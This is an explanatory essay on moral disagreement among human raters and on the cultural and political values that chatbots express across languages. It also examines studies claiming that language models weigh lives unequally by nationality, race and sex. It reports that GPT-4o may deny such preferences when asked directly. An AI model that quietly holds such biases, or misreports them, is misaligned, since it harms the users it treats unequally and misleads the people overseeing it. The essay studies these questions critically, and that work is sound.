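People whose care score was one point above their country's average gave ratings 0.14 points higher, a statistically significant difference. A one-point difference between countries' average care scores went with a 0.27-point difference in ratings, which was not significant. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues conclude that individual moral values matter more than national ones. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the estimated national effect is larger than the individual one. The national estimate is uncertain mainly because the study has thousands of people but only 21 countries.

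Their abstract also claims that moral values matter far more than geography. Individual differences clearly do matter more, but only some of them are moral. Two people in the same country would have to be almost three points apart on the five-point care scale for their ratings to differ by 0.39 points, the gap between the most and least sensitive regions.

Small regional differences can affect a product that uses one standard for everyone. The researchers compared their participants' ratings with those of Perspective API, a commercial tool that detects toxic comments. The tool's ratings matched those of participants in Latin America and the Arab countries most closely, and those of participants in Oceania and the region that includes China least closely. They also matched the ratings of people who valued care highly slightly better. Websites that use the tool adopt these default values, probably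 without knowing it.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a person's view from a group average. Judging by the ratings in Homan's study, a chatbot would be wrong about three in ten Black users if it assumed that all of them would find the lynching reply unsafe, and wrong about more than a third of White users if it assumed that none of them would.

Averages can be even more misleading when they suggest a cause. Suppose that 80 percent of people in one region are religious and 40 percent of its population find a certain joke offensive. In another region, 20 percent are religious and 20 percent are offended. It looks as if religious people object to the joke. But the figures could break down like this:

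| | Religious people offended | Other people offended | Everyone offended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First region (80% religious) | 35% | 60% | 40% |
| Second region (20% religious) | 12% | 22% | 20% |

In both regions, religious people are less likely to take offense than their neighbors. A program that used the regional averages to predict that a religious user would take offense would get the relationship backwards. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues avoided this error by separating each country's average from individual deviations.

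In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement between raters, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn against the fallacy because the effect of group identity depends on the task. For example, race, gender and politics are related to judgments of toxic language but do not consistently explain differences on less sensitive tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.

Homan's models also indicate how much group labels add to what is known about a person. A model based only on which rater had judged which conversation accounted for 58.8 percent of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection raised this to 60.4 percent. Those factors alone accounted for 28 percent, so they do carry information, but a rater's own record already contains most of it.

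### Value profiles

A person's past judgments can replace the group label. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) turn these judgments into a value profile, a short written description of one person's values. A language model called the encoder reads some of a rater's judgments and writes the profile, which might mention a tolerance for profanity and a dislike of stereotypes. A second model, the decoder, reads the profile and a new question and gives a probability for each answer. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested its predictions on the other half.

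They compared profiles with two other descriptions of a rater: the past judgments themselves, and demographic facts such as age and race. To measure how useful each description was, they calculated how much it improved the probability that the decoder gave to the rater's actual answers:

information = average log P(answer | question, description) − average log P(answer | question).

Suppose the decoder assigns the correct answer a probability of 50 percent without any description of the person, 70 percent with the person's past judgments, and 64 percent with a profile based on those judgments. Using base-2 logarithms, the judgments provide 0.49 bits of information and the profile 0.36, so the profile keeps about 73 percent of the information the judgments provide.

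Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets but drew their main conclusions from the four largest. Past judgments carried the most information in all four, and profiles kept over 70 percent of it. Demographics added little, except in a survey of Americans' political opinions, where they did better than profiles. Even there, political affiliation was the useful fact, not ethnicity. One of the four datasets is a doubtful test of personal profiles, because its "raters" are values, rights and duties that the researchers treated as people.

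Even if past judgments predict better, a written profile has the advantage that people can read and correct it. To check whether the decoder follows the plain meaning of the text, the researchers showed a language model two profiles and two sets of predicted answers and asked it to match them. It did so correctly 80 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the dataset.

A system may also not need a separate profile for every person. Sorensen and colleagues searched 100 profiles for the two, four or eight that would best predict everyone's ratings if each rater were assigned one of them. Two shared profiles kept 60 percent of the information in the chatbot safety data and 51 percent in the political survey. Eight did about as well as individual profiles. Shared profiles kept less of the information in the hate speech data, perhaps because people object to so many different things.

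In the safety data, the two clusters mainly separated raters with a high tolerance for offensive language from those who reacted strongly to negativity. The clusters predicted ratings better than country did. With four clusters, each contained people from all the demographic groups in nearly equal proportions. In the political survey, the clusters largely matched the split between liberals and conservatives, although the encoder had no access to anyone's affiliation.

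The comparison is not quite fair, because a system can use a demographic label immediately but must see some of a person's ratings before it can assign them to a cluster. It does show that the main division among these raters did not follow ethnicity or country.

### Raters a model has not met

Some earlier evidence that demographics help predict ratings may come from testing models on the same people whose ratings they were trained on. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans, who had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive various texts were. The model received either the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with a number that identified the rater.

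When the same raters appeared in training and testing, demographics improved the predictions. Each rater's identifying number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number didn't improve them further. When the test used only new raters, demographics made almost no difference.

To find out why, the researchers compared raters who had a combination of characteristics that nobody else in the test shared with raters who had a common combination. The improvement was largest for the first group, and there was no consistent improvement for the second. If a dataset has only one Latina in her sixties with a doctorate, that description identifies her, so a model can learn her individual habits from it without learning anything about Latinas, women in their sixties or people with doctorates.

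Several studies have reached conclusions more favorable to using demographic data. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) predicted individual ratings of hate speech and toxic comments. Their demographic model had an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.725 on hate speech and 0.645 on toxicity. The better of two models without demographics scored 0.608 and 0.543. Ratings were closely related to education and political ideology, and much less to race.

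But nearly all of the raters in their hate speech test were also in the training data, so the demographic descriptions could have identified individual raters there too. Much of the advantage also depended on how the researchers converted the text into numbers. With another standard method, a model that used only the text scored 0.702 and 0.613, which reduces the lead to two or three points.

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a model whose parts can specialize in different demographic groups. It did best on toxicity, offensiveness and communication between doctors and patients. On the chatbot safety data, where demographics were only weakly related to ratings, a more general language model did better. In most datasets, between 85 and 92 percent of the raters in the test data had also appeared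 in the training data. The toxicity result is stronger evidence because only 40 percent had.

*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) finds that demographic information helps mainly where there is enough training data, where the training and test raters have similar demographics, and where people disagree a lot about the test examples but not about the training examples.

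### Why labels work better for groups

Much of this apparent conflict disappears when one asks what a model is supposed to predict. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, write each judgment as

judgment = general view of the text + deviation of the rater's group + personal remainder.

A demographic label can help with the first two parts but not with the third. In three datasets, including the chatbot safety ratings and the ratings from 21 countries, no single characteristic explained more than 6.2 percent of the disagreement about a given text, and in the safety data none explained more than 1.7 percent. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

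When a model predicts an average over many people, the differences between individuals largely cancel out. Suppose half of the population finds a text offensive, but 55 percent of one group does. Knowing the group's figure reduces the squared error by only 1 percent when a program predicts one member's answer, but by roughly half when it predicts the proportion among 100 members.

Wang and colleagues found that demographic information hardly improved predictions for individuals and sometimes made them slightly worse. But when they told untrained language models about the raters and asked them to reason about the effect on each judgment, the squared error for the population as a whole fell by a third, from 0.191 to 0.128.

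A company could therefore reasonably use such labels to estimate how many people in a country will object to a reply, or to check that its raters come from more than one group. But the labels give the company little basis for deciding how the chatbot should answer a particular user.

### The price of an individual record

People do not answer consistently, which limits how accurately any record of their judgments can predict their answers. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time. If a question has two possible answers and everyone is equally inconsistent, a program that knows each person's usual answer will be right only about 85 percent of the time.

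A record also takes time to build. A model with a separate component for each person performed poorly, which Zhang and Çöltekin attribute to most raters having supplied only about 20 judgments. The raters in the chatbot safety data had supplied hundreds, but the researchers paid them. Using judgments that a person has made for other purposes can reduce the burden. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, showed a language model how individuals had labeled the sentiment, emotion, arguments and topics of texts. This helped it predict which values the same individuals would see in a text.

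Privacy is harder to protect when the record is informative. A value profile can reveal political or religious views that someone never meant to disclose, as the clusters in the political survey revealed ideology. It can also be wrong, because different values may lead to the same judgments and the encoder may infer the wrong ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles, or write their own with the help of an interview. They also point out that people can choose their values to some extent, but not their country of birth, so a profile that someone has approved may be a fairer basis for treating them differently.

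None of this helps with a new user who has not judged anything yet. A system can instead ask users about their values directly. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) did this with 959 Americans, who each rated, from 1 to 6, how similar the people in 57 short descriptions were to them. The answers produce scores for 19 values, measured against the participant's own average, so someone who rates everything highly does not appear to hold every value more strongly than other people do. However, 57 questions are a lot to ask of a user who only wants help with a small task, such as writing an email.

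If a few shared profiles are enough, a system needs far less information from each person. Suppose cautious people have a 60 percent chance of rating each of ten test replies unsafe, and tolerant people have a 30 percent chance. A program that classifies people as cautious if they give at least five "unsafe" ratings will be right about 84 percent of the time. The woman from São Paulo could rate those ten replies without disclosing her birthplace or race.

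## National values in chatbots and in the rules for them

A chatbot answers a new user's first question before it has any information about that user. Its starting values come from its training text, its developer's choices and, in some countries, the law. Researchers compare models' answers with national survey results to find out whose values the answers reflect.

### Comparing a model with a survey

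Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, used a method that several later studies borrowed. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, the beginning of a sentence such as "In Japan getting a divorce is" and recorded the probabilities it gave to two opposite endings:

score = log(P("right") / P("wrong")).

If "right" has a probability of 3 percent and "wrong" 1.5 percent, the score is the natural logarithm of their ratio, 2, which is about 0.7. A positive score counts as approval. The researchers averaged the scores over five pairs of endings for 19 topics in 55 countries and compared the averages with the average answers in the World Values Survey.

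The correlation was 0.41, or 0.35 when GPT-3 answered multiple-choice questions instead. The correlation with the moral judgments of a group of English speakers was 0.85, but that test was easier because it included many statements that nearly everyone accepts, such as that one should not kill people. GPT-3 overestimated how tolerant non-Western and poorer countries were of abortion, political violence and wife-beating, and underestimated how tolerant rich Western countries were of homosexuality and divorce.

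Two years later, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) tested 20 models in *EvalMORAAL* and found a correlation of 0.90 for the best one, Claude 3 Opus, which made the problem seem largely solved. But the average over all the models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others.

But each data point in these correlations is one topic in one country, so a model can do well just by ranking the topics correctly. Suppose a survey covers two topics in two countries, on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable):

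| | Survey | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, country A | −0.9 | −0.85 |
| Theft, country B | −0.8 | −0.85 |
| Divorce, country A | 0.2 | 0 |
| Divorce, country B | −0.2 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.95, even though the model gives the same answers for both countries. To find out whether a model can distinguish between countries, one has to compare them within each topic.

### Countries that look too similar

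*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) measures how much national averages vary on each topic. The variance between countries averaged 0.075 across topics in the survey, but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models. In terms of standard deviation, countries differed about a quarter to a half as much in the models as in the survey.

The largest model in that test had 774 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots. The researchers also entered missing answers as 0 on a scale from 1 to 10. This counts someone who declined to answer as stricter than someone who answered "never", and it may have exaggerated the differences between countries.

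Much stronger models have the same fault. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how people in 90 societies had rated 150 everyday situations, such as laughing or flirting in various places. The models' estimates varied between societies only 43 to 49 percent as much as the real ratings did. Within a single society, the estimates were spread too widely, so a tendency to avoid extreme numbers does not explain the low variation between societies.

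They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. For the average situation, the correlation between their estimates and the survey results was only 0.23 to 0.33. It was much higher for kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in these behaviors than about differences in where one may read a newspaper.

It may seem that a developer could fix the first problem by stretching the estimates, but the second problem prevents this. If a model's estimates have k times the true spread and a correlation of r with the truth, their squared error is roughly

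1 + k² − 2kr

times the error of giving every society the same worldwide average. For GPT-5, k is 0.49 and r is 0.27, so the result is about 0.98, and 90 separate estimates are hardly better than one. Stretching them to the true spread would raise it to 1.46. A model that knows this little about national differences should make them small.

When the researchers named no society, the models' ratings were closest to their own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four, and second closest in the fourth. The models therefore default to their own estimate of American opinion, but these default ratings were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey.

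The models may hold more information than their answers show. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how models represent countries internally with how people in those countries answer the World Values Survey. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether their models lacked knowledge of other societies or failed to use it.

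Even perfectly accurate national averages would be a poor guide to one user's values, because only 7.4 percent of the disagreement in Desmet and colleagues' surveys was between countries rather than within them.

### The language of the question

A chatbot often has no reliable information about a user's country, but it always has the language of the question. The woman from São Paulo might write to it in English at work and in Portuguese at home. Her moral judgments may differ a little between the two, because people tend to be more lenient in a foreign language, but she doesn't switch between American and Brazilian values.

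In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages. They measured how far each kind of prompt moved the answers from the model's default answer in English, and how much closer it brought them to the survey results for the relevant country. All distances run from 0 to 1.

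| Prompt | Change in the answers | Movement towards the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the country's language | 0.105 to 0.137 | −0.034 to 0.012 |
| User also names their country | 0.150 to 0.169 | −0.007 to 0.038 |
| Model answers as if from that country | 0.192 to 0.216 | 0.019 to 0.059 |
| Model predicts how someone from there would answer | 0.209 to 0.261 | 0.019 to 0.075 |

Changing only the language changed the answers, but in three of the four models it moved them slightly away from what speakers of that language think. Asking for a prediction worked best in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it tied with role-play, but in GPT-5.4 it closed only about a fifth of the original gap. Part of the gap can never close, because a single answer can't match a population whose members disagree. If 62 percent of a country says yes, a model that answers yes is still off by 0.38.

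The models did best on religion and worst on trust in institutions. They also did better for Jordan, Egypt and India than for Britain and Canada, which required a smaller adjustment that the models often got wrong.

Countries that share a language can also differ in their norms. In the everyday norms survey, Algerians and Saudis gave different answers to the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models in that study reproduced the difference, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic.

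Using a model from a developer in the country in question does not help much either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on two moral questionnaires. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese or telling the model it was Chinese reduced the resemblance only slightly. One questionnaire may be a poor test, because the average Chinese answers to it were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The other consisted of the 19 moral questions of the World Values Survey. The average Chinese answers to these were closer to those of individual Chinese people, but the models still answered more like Americans.

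### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so asking a question in Chinese may change how a model understands a conflict or how it then reasons about it. To separate these effects, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave nine models 847 personal conflicts from an American web forum. They presented the conflicts in English or Chinese and told the models to reason in English or Chinese, testing all four combinations.

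Changing the language the models reasoned in shifted the share of people they blamed by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. The figures were almost the same for a second set of 1,048 Chinese dilemmas.

The models generally blamed people less in Chinese than in English, but the order of their priorities hardly changed. A consideration such as harm or loyalty that counted heavily in English also counted heavily in Chinese. If the models had switched to Chinese values, one would expect the order to have changed more.

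The instruction to reason in Chinese also described the model as a native Chinese speaker, so some of the effect may come from playing a role. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning tended to go with milder verdicts. Li and colleagues can therefore show that the language of reasoning matters, but they cannot explain why it does.

Ordinary advice changes with language too. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked small and medium-sized models 20 questions in several languages. The questions covered subjects such as health and business and contained no cultural details. Even after the answers were translated into English, another model could usually match them to the culture of the original language. The answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were also worse than those in English. A user who writes in Hindi may therefore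 get worse advice that also assumes an Indian setting, even if she lives elsewhere.

No simple correction can remove a language's influence, because that influence varies by subject. *Clash of Languages* (2026) finds that the position a model treats as politically neutral changes with the language of the prompt, but no language shifts it in the same direction on all 14 topics.

One proposed explanation is that languages reflect how well their speakers' institutions work. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six models in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali, about acts such as bribery and tax evasion. When the questions named the institutions involved, the answers varied between languages no more than they did for private dilemmas. When the questions left the institutions' failings unclear, the answers varied more. But this variation did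 not significantly follow real differences in corruption and the rule of law across all nine languages. The link appeared only when Chinese was excluded in an unplanned exploratory analysis.

### The morals of 14 stories

People can choose what to judge in a story, whereas in a survey they rate a given act. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, each into all 14 countries' main languages. Three people wrote down the moral of each story in each language, and each person wrote only one, for a total of 588 morals. Wu and Piper gave seven language models the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

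The researchers used software that scores how close two texts are in meaning. The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for stories were closer to the average person's than people's morals were to one another's. But the two models' morals for the same story varied much less from language to language than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in its moral in 12 of the 14 languages. Morals from two small models varied more than people's, probably because those morals were worse.

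The human results make it harder to conclude that the models erase cultures. Morals by two people who wrote in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Those by two people who shared a language were only 0.011 more similar, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Most of the variety in the human morals therefore came from differences between individuals, as in the surveys, and a single model answering 14 times lacks that kind of variety. Comparing a model's answers across languages with its repeated answers in one language would be a better test of how much culture it leaves out.

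The models also favored popular values. The morals they wrote mentioned security and kindness to others more often than those written by people, and power and pleasure less often. In more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, readers slightly preferred human morals from their own culture to those from other cultures, but they preferred GPT-4o's to both. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore have little reason to notice these differences.

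### What Claude expresses in 20 languages

These tests use questions that researchers wrote. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* examined 309,815 real conversations in which users had given its chatbot Claude a subjective task, such as giving feedback on a plan. The sample covered three versions of Claude and 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination.

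Claude itself labeled each conversation for the presence of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed, and then looked for values that tend to appear together. They found four axes:

| Axis | Languages furthest towards each end |
|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigor | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
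| Depth or brevity | English; Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Dutch; Indonesian |

"Execution" here means a polished, confident answer, as opposed to one that is openly uncertain. In Anthropic's example, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who each show Claude the same business plan could form different opinions of how good it is.

The versions of Claude differed as well. On average, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61 percent of the time. Updating to a new model can therefore change the values a user encounters by default, even if the user's language stays the same.

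All four axes together account for only 15 percent of the variation that remains after the adjustments. The Decoder also points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which assigned the labels, belongs to the model family under study, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out that it labels some languages differently. Warmth and brevity are mostly matters of manner, and the study does not show that Claude holds different views on abortion in Arabic and in English.

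Anthropic did not choose these differences deliberately, and does not yet know what causes them or how many of them users want. A warmer tone in Hindi may be good manners, but it may also mean that a Hindi speaker gets less frank advice about her savings.

### Choosing a chatbot's values on purpose

Governments, companies and members of the public have all tried to set such values deliberately. In 2023, China's internet regulator and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which legally require chatbots for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and age, which is similar to a requirement in the German rules for driverless cars.

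In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts answers. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to write these principles into contracts.

Developers also publish their own documents. Anthropic trains Claude on a text it calls a constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. The document sets out a chain of command that puts OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from businesses that use the company's models, then instructions from users.

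Some developers have asked the public what rules chatbots should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted and scored each rule by multiplying the groups' levels of support. A rule supported by 65 percent of both groups scores 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42. A rule supported by 90 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other scores only 0.36, though its average support is the same if the groups are equally large. Anthropic trained a test model on the resulting rules and later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution of its commercial models.

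In August 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in several countries, who had ranked possible answers to contested questions. OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with and kept the rest.

| | Fixed | May vary | Who has little say |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | Official values; bans on content that promotes subversion or separatism | Services offered only abroad | Citizens who reject the official view, including members of ethnic minorities |
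| US order | Truthfulness and neutrality in models that agencies buy | Models for other customers; opinions a user asks for | Americans who regard diversity and inclusion as moral standards |
| Anthropic's constitution | A few absolute prohibitions | Many defaults, by business and user | Nearly everyone outside the company |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Rules at the top of the chain | Defaults lower down, by business and user | Nearly everyone outside the company |
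| Collective Constitutional AI | Rules that both opinion groups supported | Nothing by user or country | People outside the US; small groups with unusual views |
| OpenAI's survey | The changes OpenAI accepts | As in the Model Spec | Anyone whose country supplied few or no participants |

Both governments can claim to act for their nations, but each treats its nation as having one set of values. That doesn't describe any country in the surveys well, because most disagreement is between fellow citizens. The American order leaves more room for individuals, since a user can still ask for a partisan answer. But someone has to decide what counts as neutral, and *Clash of Languages* suggests that what a model treats as neutral depends on the language used.

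The companies' documents allow more variation between users, which fits the evidence that moral values differ more between individuals than between countries. They contain less about culture. Anthropic acknowledges that its constitution does not specify how Claude's values should differ between languages, and thinks deciding this would require weighing the views of their speakers.

Consultations let outsiders give their views, but the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. They are also small. If 1,000 participants were spread evenly over 20 countries, each country would have 50, and a national percentage could be off by 14 points in either direction. A developer can use such a survey to find rules that people in many places dislike, but not to learn what Kenyans want, let alone what the Luo or the Kikuyu want.

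### How far the rules determine the answers

The principles in a chatbot's rules can conflict. Anthropic describes a project in which researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between two principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, even when they came from the same company. The researchers also used the scenarios to find contradictions and ambiguities in the specification they studied. If a document asks for both kindness and frankness but doesn't say which matters more when a business plan is bad, the model's choice will depend on its training data, and perhaps differ between Hindi and Russian.

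A law does not produce uniform answers either. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a test, published in October, in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked models from several countries hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. Chinese companies are still subject to content rules, some of them political, but some of their models openly criticized the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed major areas of abuse.

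DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, and often endorsed official positions instead. Most models, including American ones, were more favorable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger in the Chinese models. Answers to the same political questions were generally less favorable to China when models were told they were working for a company in the United States, or when the Chinese models were run as coding agents.

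The test counts an answer as pro-China if it either agrees with official positions or describes the government favorably by the standards of Western liberal democracy, so the middle of the scale is a political judgment. Forcing the models to answer yes or no changed some results substantially and led more models to reason about what answer they were expected to give.

Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models answer moral questions much as Americans do, while Ozerov found that many of them repeat the Chinese government's political views. The studies tested models from different years, but their results are compatible if the Chinese rules have mainly affected political answers. If so, a user in Shanghai who asks about Taiwan will probably get the government's view, while one who asks about divorce or euthanasia may get an answer closer to an American's.

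## Measuring how language models weigh lives by nationality and race

Training can lead a language model to value some groups' lives more than others', even if nobody chose this. Because these values aren't written down as rules, researchers have to infer them from the model's answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, values one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. The paper argues that such values emerge as models grow, despite developers' existing efforts to control them.

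The researchers calculated this ratio from GPT-4o's answers to short hypothetical questions, so its meaning depends on both the questions and the calculation. GPT-4o never output the ratio, and nobody observed the model making such a trade.

### Forced choices and fitted utilities

Mazeika and colleagues showed a model two outcomes, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to reply only with A or B. Their main list had 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. To compare nationalities, they used outcomes in which a certain number of people in one country are saved from terminal illness. They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes, because some models tend to pick A or B regardless of content.

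The answers give a probability for each pair of outcomes. The researchers then looked for the utilities that best explain all these probabilities together. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a gap into a probability, as in the voting system for driverless cars. If the square root is 1, a gap of 0.7 means that the model chooses x 76 percent of the time.

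A computer can fit such numbers to any set of answers, even random ones, so the researchers tested how well the numbers predicted choices not used in the fitting. The predictions were better for larger models, whose choices were also more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled sets of three options formed a cycle, where the model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. This is good evidence that the answers follow a consistent order, at least when the questions are asked in this way.

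### From utilities to exchange rates

To compare countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of rescuing different numbers of people from each one:

U = a ln(N) + b.

N is the number of people, and b is the utility of rescuing one person, because ln(1) is 0. The slope a measures how much utility depends on N. Because of the logarithm, going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from 500 to 1,000. The researchers left out any group whose utilities did not fit such a curve closely.

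An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that the fitted model treats as equal to one unit of another. For lives in two countries, it is calculated from the numbers of people at which the countries' curves reach the same utility. By this measure, GPT-4o ranked lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Among the 11 countries listed, Nigeria ranked first and the United States last. By the same method, about ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly.

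A computer calculates the American lung score by multiplying weights that a board voted on, but GPT-4o does not look up a rate for Japan before it answers. The researchers could predict the utilities of outcomes from the internal activity of open models, where they could measure it, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. That makes it less likely that the utilities exist only in the researchers' formula, but it does not show that a particular ratio between two nationalities governs anything a model does.

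### Why a small gap can give a large rate

Suppose the curves for countries A and B have the same slope, and A's is higher by a constant gap. Setting the two utilities equal gives

a ln(N_B) = a ln(N_A) + gap,

so

N_B / N_A = exp(gap / a).

The gap is divided by the slope before it goes into the exponential. The table shows the result for a gap of 0.7, again with the square root in the probability formula equal to 1.

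| Slope a | Utility added by doubling the lives saved | Chance of choosing A when the numbers are equal | Lives in B equal to one life in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 76% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 76% | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 76% | 16 |

All three models prefer A equally often when the same number of lives is at stake in each country. The rate rises from 2 to 16 only because the last model's answers depend less on how many people it would save. Given a choice between saving 1,000 people in B and one person in A, that model would still save the one person about 15 percent of the time. It seems odd to describe this as valuing people in A highly, since the model is also nearly indifferent to saving hundreds more people in A.

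A low slope also magnifies errors. If the estimated gap is 0.1 too large, the rate is 11 percent too high when a is 1 and 49 percent too high when a is 0.25. A critic who reran the published code found that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000. The study's first author replied that some such noise is normal, and that comparing every pair instead of a sample usually puts the amounts in the right order.

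When the slopes differ, the rate changes with the number of people saved. Suppose A's curve is 0.4 ln(N) + 1.5 and B's is 0.5 ln(N) + 1. Saving one person in A then equals saving 2.7 people in B, but saving 1,000 people in A equals saving only 683 in B. For equal numbers of people, the fitted model favors A when the numbers are small and B when they are large. The statement "one life in A is worth 2.7 in B" is therefore accurate only when one person in A is saved.

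As in the kidney survey, a strong preference for one option does not show how much more it is worth. Varying the number of lives and fitting a log curve is meant to get around this problem, but it works only to the extent that the model's answers change with that number as the answers of someone counting lives would.

### Race, sex and immigration status

In October 2025 a pseudonymous blogger applied a similar method to race, sex and immigration status, and another writer shared the results in a forum post. The blogger tested newer models than GPT-4o, though companies have since replaced most of them too.

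| Model | White lives equal to one Black life | White lives equal to one South Asian life |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Grok 4 Fast | about 1 | about 1 |

GPT-5 gave almost equal weight to all groups except White people. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 did much the same. Most models also favored women over men, but to widely varying degrees. Claude Haiku 4.5 weighted a man's life at about two thirds of a woman's, and GPT-5 Mini weighted it at less than a quarter.

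The results for immigrants raise doubts about what these numbers measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other group in that comparison and "illegal aliens" below every group except immigration officers. Because the two phrases refer to largely the same people, a model that was valuing their lives should have ranked them close together, so its answers must depend heavily on the connotations of the words. Connotations may also affect the results for "White". One reader of the post guessed that "American with German ancestry" would rank much higher, which would be easy to test.

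The racial rates also depend on categories that change. In March 2024, the US government moved people of Middle Eastern descent out of the White category. If GPT-5's rate of 20 to 1 were a real policy, this change would have made a Lebanese American's life about 20 times as valuable.

The blogger believed that Grok's equal rates were deliberate, mainly because they resemble the views of Elon Musk, whose company developed it. Another possible explanation is that Grok nearly always chooses to save the larger number. The formula gives such a model a high slope and rates close to 1, even if it leans towards one group whenever the numbers are equal. With a slope of 7, the gap of 0.7 gives a rate of only 1.1.

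### Spelling out who dies

The critic who reran the code suspected that GPT-4o was comparing two pieces of news instead of deciding whom to save. News that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria is good, but the same news about someone in the United States is less welcome because it also means that the person caught a disease that is very rare there. A model could then rank the Nigerian's rescue higher without valuing Nigerians' lives more.

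The original question about 600 Christians and 500 Muslims mentioned only who would be saved under each option. The critic added who would die, so that one option became "600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die" and the other the reverse. The rates for GPT-4o moved much closer to 1:

| | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
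| Japanese lives equal to one Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
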